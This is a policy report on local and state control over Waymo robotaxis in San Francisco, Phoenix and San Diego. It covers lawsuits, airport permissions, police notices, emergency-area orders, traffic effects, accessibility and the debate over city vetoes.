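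KitKat's death is very weak evidence that the cars endanger people. It is better evidence of a narrower problem, which San Francisco's firefighters had already run into. People on the street who notice something the car has missed have no quick way to alert it. The bystander could probably have held the car still by standing in front of it, but two men who want a passenger's phone number can stop a car the same way.

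## What power do cities and airports have over where the cars go?

Neither Phoenix nor San Francisco can license robotaxis, limit their number or ban them from its streets. Arizona's legislature ruled that out in 2021, and in California the DMV and the CPUC make those decisions. Cities have more power over property. They set the rules for curbs, decide where a company can put a depot, and own the three large airports that Waymo serves in the two markets. An airport can refuse Waymo access or require it to pass tests first.

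### Curbs, taxes and depots

In 2023 the CPUC answered complaints about local control by saying that cities may issue traffic tickets, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). Cities could do this for parking violations. San Francisco gave Waymo 589 parking tickets in 2024, about two for each of the roughly 300 cars it had there, for a total of $65,065. But California's rules assumed that a ticket for bad driving goes to a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn near a drunk-driving checkpoint and had no driver to cite.

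San Francisco can also tax the rides. Since 2020 it has charged a 3.25 percent tax on private Uber, Lyft and robotaxi rides that start in the city. On Waymo's average quoted fare of $20.43 in spring 2025, that comes to about 66 cents. In November 2024 a majority of voters backed a further tax on the companies to pay for public transit, but it never took effect because a rival measure on the same ballot won more votes and contained a clause that canceled it.

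Cities have more influence over land use, since a fleet has to charge somewhere nearby. Santa Monica, in the Los Angeles area, ordered Waymo in late 2025 to stop using two charging lots overnight after neighbors complained about noise and lights, and the dispute went to court. Such orders can make a depot quieter or more expensive, but they can't easily keep the cars out of a city, because the cars can drive in from a depot in the next town.

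### San Francisco's lawsuit

San Francisco's agencies fought Waymo's permit before the California Public Utilities Commission approved it in August 2023. SFMTA, the city's transportation agency, objected that the permit would cover more than 95 percent of the city's road miles, including downtown at rush hour. After the approval, Waymo could add cars and hours without asking the commission, the city or the public. When the commission refused to reverse its vote, the city and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, challenged the decision in the state Court of Appeal.

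They lost on January 14, 2025. The law firm Perkins Coie's account of the ruling, *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, explains that the case was hard to win because the court presumes the commission's findings are correct and overturns them only if "no reasonable person could reach the conclusions it did."

The city mainly argued that the commission had considered the safety of passengers but not of other people on the road. The judges thought it reasonable to leave road safety to the DMV, which knew far more about it. They also noted that nobody, including the city, had challenged the 2020 decision that divided the work this way.

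The city also argued that an advice letter was the wrong procedure for such a controversial permit, but the court let the commission choose its own procedures. The judges rejected the city's claim that driverless cars crashed more often than human drivers, calling it an "extrapolated number" based on limited data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025). They accepted that Waymo had a good safety record because its incidents were few and mostly minor. Isolated traffic violations didn't change that, since the commission denies permits only for repeated or egregious ones.

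The case ended 17 months after the commission's vote, and by then Waymo had opened to everyone in the city and expanded beyond it. A city that dislikes the policy has to object when the commission writes it, which may be years before the cars arrive. That makes the CPUC's current rulemaking more important to cities than any single permit. Opponents seem to have understood this. The judge acknowledged in CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026) that some of them rallied at the first conference of the parties on January 9, 2026.

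### A friendlier mayor and a divided city

Daniel Lurie became mayor of San Francisco six days before the court ruled. In April 2025 he invited Waymo onto Market Street, the main downtown street, which the city had closed to most private cars in 2020 to speed up buses and protect cyclists. That August, Waymo and the more expensive black cars from Uber and Lyft began picking up passengers there outside the busiest commuting hours. Transit advocates and the bus drivers' union objected. The city therefore has some power over individual streets, although here it used that power to let the cars in.

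No San Francisco agency protested when Waymo asked the CPUC for more territory in January 2026. None of the new territory was inside the city, so city agencies had less reason to object than in 2023. The CPUC recorded letters of support from the city's chamber of commerce, hotel council and restaurant association.

San Francisco's elected supervisors have been more critical. Sitting as the board of the county transportation authority (SFCTA), they approved an outline of a different permit system in the *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025). The authority has since urged the CPUC to let companies into airports in phases that depend on performance. After a robotaxi killed the cat KitKat, Supervisor Jackie Fielder went further and proposed asking the state to let each county's voters decide whether to allow driverless cars.

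The mayor's support also has limits. After the gridlock of July 4, 2026, he asked the state for tougher rules. A supervisor proposed fining companies whose cars get in the way of emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). Rep. Kevin Mullin, whose district is just south of the city, introduced a federal bill on the same problem, and San Francisco leaders supported it (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

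### Bills and unions in Sacramento

State legislators have repeatedly considered giving cities more power. In 2024 Senator Dave Cortese of San José proposed letting cities require their own permits and cap the number of robotaxis. He withdrew the bill that summer after it ran into trouble in the Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a separate bill that year that would have made companies report more incidents, but he signed Assembly Bill 1777, which created the police notices described below.

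Unions have been the most consistent opponents. The Teamsters backed two bills to require a human in heavy driverless trucks, and Newsom vetoed both. Drivers' unions have an interest in slowing the spread of driverless cars, but they also have more staff and money to lobby in Sacramento than a city transportation department does. Without them, local control would probably get less attention there.

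The only direct penalty cities have won so far is the power, from 2028, to fine companies when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. That threshold is high, because a fire can spread a long way in far less time. The 40-minute delay that a Waymo car caused an ambulance during the December 2025 power cut would probably have met it.

### Phoenix and its suburbs

Cities around Phoenix have mostly tried to attract the cars. In 2018 Chandler changed its zoning code so that developers could build up to 40 percent fewer parking spaces if they provided passenger pick-up and drop-off areas. Its public on-demand transit service, Chandler Flex, now uses some Waymo cars, so residents can ride in one for about the price of a bus ride. Mesa has the factory that equips new cars, and its jobs.

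Tempe had the most reason to object, after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg there in 2018. Its mayor supported a halt to Uber's testing, but the order came from Governor Ducey.

Friendly relations are only weak evidence that Phoenix-area cities are content, because officials who can't refuse a company gain little by quarreling with it. Mesa's repeated requests for more service are better evidence, since the city didn't have to make them. Complaints have mostly been about single incidents, such as the car that stopped on light rail tracks in January 2026. No Phoenix agency appears to have kept a log of stalled cars like San Francisco's, so problems there may also be easier to miss.

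### Where consent is binding

Under California's rules for hired cars, a company can operate at an airport only with permission from both the CPUC and the airport. The commission can suspend the authority of a company that consistently breaks the airport's traffic or safety rules. Before the commission's 2020 decision, San Francisco International Airport (SFO) raised concerns about terrorism and about how the cars would respond to hand signals. The commission called these concerns serious but left them to the DMV, while confirming that each airport could refuse permission, according to CleanTechnica's *Robotaxis Can Now Collect Cash Money From Passengers In California* (2020). Six years later Waymo recalled its fleet because the cars did not reliably obey police directing traffic by hand, so SFO's concern about hand signals was justified.

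| | Phoenix Sky Harbor | San José Mineta | San Francisco International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | City of Phoenix | City of San José | City of San Francisco |
| First public rides | December 2022 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Steps | Train station first, then the terminal curb at night, later at all hours | Testing, then public rides | Specialist at the wheel, then driverless trips for Waymo and airport staff, then paid rides for some customers |
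| First pickup point | 44th Street station, by Sky Train | Terminal curb | Rental Car Center, by AirTrain |
| Time taken | About 18 months or less from the station to the curb at night | About ten weeks from announcement to opening | About ten months from the mapping permit to paid rides |

SFO was the slowest to agree. In March 2025 it let Waymo map its roads with human drivers. The permit reportedly barred Waymo from using the cars there to move commercial goods, which had been a concern of the Teamsters. A three-stage pilot followed in September. Future Travel Experience's *SFO approves Waymo’s fully autonomous ride service for passengers* (2026) describes the last two stages, in which airport staff rode along with Waymo's employees before customers could pay for trips. Airport officials could therefore see how the cars behaved, a chance no city official gets before Waymo opens a new neighborhood.

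Paid robotaxi rides at San Francisco Airport began in late January 2026 (Pack, 2026, *Autonomous taxi service approved to begin passenger operations at San Francisco Airport*). Passengers met their cars at the Rental Car Center, an AirTrain ride from the terminals (International Airport Review). This was less convenient than the curbside pickup at San José, but a car that stalled at the Rental Car Center would not block the terminals. Sky Harbor had taken much the same precaution three years earlier by using its train station for pickups.

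The difference between the airports seems to be mostly political. All three belong to cities, and San Francisco's mayor appoints the commission that runs SFO. San José's mayor, Matt Mahan, promoted Waymo's arrival there, and SFO moved quickly only after Daniel Lurie became mayor. So a city can keep robotaxis out of its airport, but whether it does depends on who is in charge.

Airports also set fees. Phoenix charged Uber and Lyft $4 for each airport pickup and drop-off from 2020, after the state's supreme court upheld the fee against a challenge by Arizona's attorney general. Waymo presumably pays something similar. A city can therefore charge robotaxis for using its terminals even if it can't charge them for using its streets.

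In the CPUC's rulemaking, taxi workers wanted the commission to consider banning robotaxis from terminals, and the service employees' union wanted it to publish the airport contracts. Los Angeles, the union and the taxi workers wanted data on trips or congestion at airports, which Waymo, Zoox, Lyft and Tesla opposed. The September 2026 proposal requires only that commission staff post the airport's written permission (CPUC), so travelers would know that an airport agreed but not necessarily what it got in return.

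### Police notices and orders to leave

Since July 1, 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that the notice is coming, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The company has to report the notice to the DMV, normally within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine, but the DMV can use these reports to see patterns across cities and act on a company's permit.

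Arizona has let police ticket the company itself since Ducey's 2018 order. In principle that is stricter than California's notice, but the officer who stopped a Waymo car in the wrong lane in Phoenix in June 2024 did not issue a ticket. According to the dispatch record, he was unable to cite a computer, and a police spokesman later said that ticketing the company was possible but not practical. In California, officers at least have a form for the notice and somewhere to send it. Neither the DMV nor the police appear to have published a count of notices, so it's hard to tell whether officers use them.

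On the same day, emergency officials in California also gained the power to send a company an electronic message marking out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The law also requires a dedicated emergency phone line and equipment that lets people near the car talk to a remote operator.

During the power cut of December 2025, a Waymo car blocked a fire crew even though the city had told companies to avoid the area. Under the new law, Waymo would have had to redirect its fleet almost at once. That would help with cars still on their way, but a car already waiting for a remote agent or stuck behind another car can't leave just because the company orders it to.

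The law was three days old when dozens of cars got stuck after the July 4 fireworks. For Fleet Week in October, a festival with navy ships and an air show, San Francisco set limits in advance. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the city allowed no Waymo pickups or drop-offs north of Lombard Street in the Marina district or north of Francisco Street near Fisherman's Wharf, and put much of the Embarcadero, the waterfront road, off limits. An event planned months ahead is hardly an emergency, so the city probably relied on Waymo's cooperation as much as on the new law, but this is still the clearest case of San Francisco deciding where the cars could go.

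### San Diego asks for the same power

San Diego faced the problem later and could learn from San Francisco's experience. On September 14, 2026, while Waymo was admitting its first invited riders, the city council voted unanimously to urge state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate (Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). Earlier that day, two members, Sean Elo-Rivera and Marni von Wilpert, had appeared with transport workers and labor leaders, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026).

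The vote had no legal effect on Waymo, which opened to everyone in the city a month later. In November, after the freeway order and an incident at a trolley station, local transport officials again asked for more control (Murga 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). The Metropolitan Transit System had warned the CPUC of disruption to the trolley, but CPUC staff rejected its protest in August. Murga reports one incident, which is too little to show that the transit system was right about how often disruptions would happen.

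### Do the cars add to traffic?

Some evidence supports the complaint about empty cars. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car. If empty cars crash about as often per mile as occupied ones, roughly half of Waymo's miles were empty, though with so few crashes the true share could be anywhere from 36 to 61 percent. California's air regulator estimated that Uber and Lyft cars drove about 39 percent of their miles without a passenger in 2018. Robotaxis probably drive a somewhat larger share of their miles empty than ordinary ride-hailing cars do, but the 39 percent estimate falls within Waymo's range.

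Their total mileage matters more for traffic. Between October 2025 and June 2026, Waymo's Bay Area fleet drove about 160,000 rider-only miles a day. In 2016, Uber and Lyft drove about 570,000 miles on a typical weekday within San Francisco, which the county transportation authority put at 6.5 percent of all driving there. Even if Waymo drove all its Bay Area miles inside the city, it would account for less than 2 percent of driving there, assuming total traffic is about the same as in 2016. Some of those miles also replace Uber trips, so the cars can't yet be a major cause of citywide congestion.

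That could change if the fleet grows several times over. The same authority attributed about half of the increase in San Francisco's congestion between 2010 and 2016 to Uber and Lyft, which had also started small. A few cars stalled on a busy corner can also cause long delays that mileage figures don't capture.

### Transit riders, wheelchair users and neglected neighborhoods

Nobody has published a good measure of how many riders Waymo takes from buses and trains. A survey of ride-hailing users in seven large American cities found that 49 to 61 percent of their trips would otherwise have been made on foot, by bike or by transit, or not at all. Receipts from Waymo's customers also suggest that most of their robotaxi trips did not replace Uber or Lyft. But a Waymo trip costs several times as much as a bus fare, so few people can afford to switch for their daily commute. Ridership on Muni,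 San Francisco's bus and rail system, kept recovering in 2024 and 2025 while Waymo grew quickly, so any loss of riders to Waymo was too small to stop the recovery. The harm to transit is easier to see when a stalled robotaxi delays a full bus.

Access for disabled people depends on the disability. Blind riders' organizations are among Waymo's most reliable supporters. The National Federation of the Blind of California and San Francisco's LightHouse for the Blind both wrote to the CPUC in favor of its 2026 expansion. Riders can sound the horn to find their car. Wheelchair users who can move to a seat and fold their chair can also ride. Those who must stay in their chairs can't get into Waymo's standard cars, so the company sends an accessible vehicle with a human driver. This is a fair way to get them across town, but it doesn't let them ride without a driver.

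The state could have required more on accessibility. Streetsblog California's *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision* (2020) carried an op-ed that faulted the 2020 rules for not pushing companies toward accessible designs. California also collects ten cents a ride from Uber and Lyft to pay for wheelchair-accessible service, but robotaxi companies apparently don't pay it because the CPUC classifies them separately. San Francisco has for decades used its taxi permits to put cabs with ramps on the street, but it has no similar power over Waymo.

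Waymo serves all of San Francisco, so unequal coverage isn't much of an issue within the city. The complaint is stronger in the wider region, where Waymo opened Palo Alto, Menlo Park and Cupertino before any part of Oakland or Richmond. In greater Phoenix, its latest addition was mostly in Gilbert and Chandler, and a typical household in Gilbert earns roughly one and a half times as much as one in the city of Phoenix.

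Income may not be the reason. Waymo has its headquarters in Mountain View, so it made sense to start nearby, and it wasn't permitted to charge for driverless rides in Oakland until August 2026. Its cars also can't currently use freeways, including the Bay Bridge. To separate these explanations, outsiders would need to know how many people request rides in each area and how long they wait. The companies already report to the CPUC on service to disadvantaged communities, so the commission could publish much of this. Mesa can keep asking companies to serve every neighborhood, but it can't make this a condition of their license, as a taxi regulator can.

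### How much should cities control?

Operators argue, as Waymo did against San Diego's transit agency, that a city veto would fragment the service. A trip from San Francisco to San José passes through more than a dozen cities, and if a few small suburbs refused, people on both sides of them would lose the route. Each city would also need engineers who can judge a driving system, and even the CPUC relies on the DMV for that.

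This is a good argument against letting every city decide whether the cars are safe, but a weaker one against local rules on curbs, events and fleet size. San Diego's transit agency already regulates taxis for several cities at once, so local control doesn't have to mean different rules in every city. City officials also know things that state regulators don't, such as which streets fire engines use and when a fireworks show ends.

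Some supporters of local control want it in order to keep the cars out. The San Diego taxi committee asked the CPUC to deny Waymo's request because of the jobs that would be lost, and Fielder's proposal would let a county ban robotaxis regardless of their safety record. A state could give cities more say without risking local bans by letting them set when and where the cars may stop, as San Francisco did for Fleet Week, while still deciding for itself which companies to admit.
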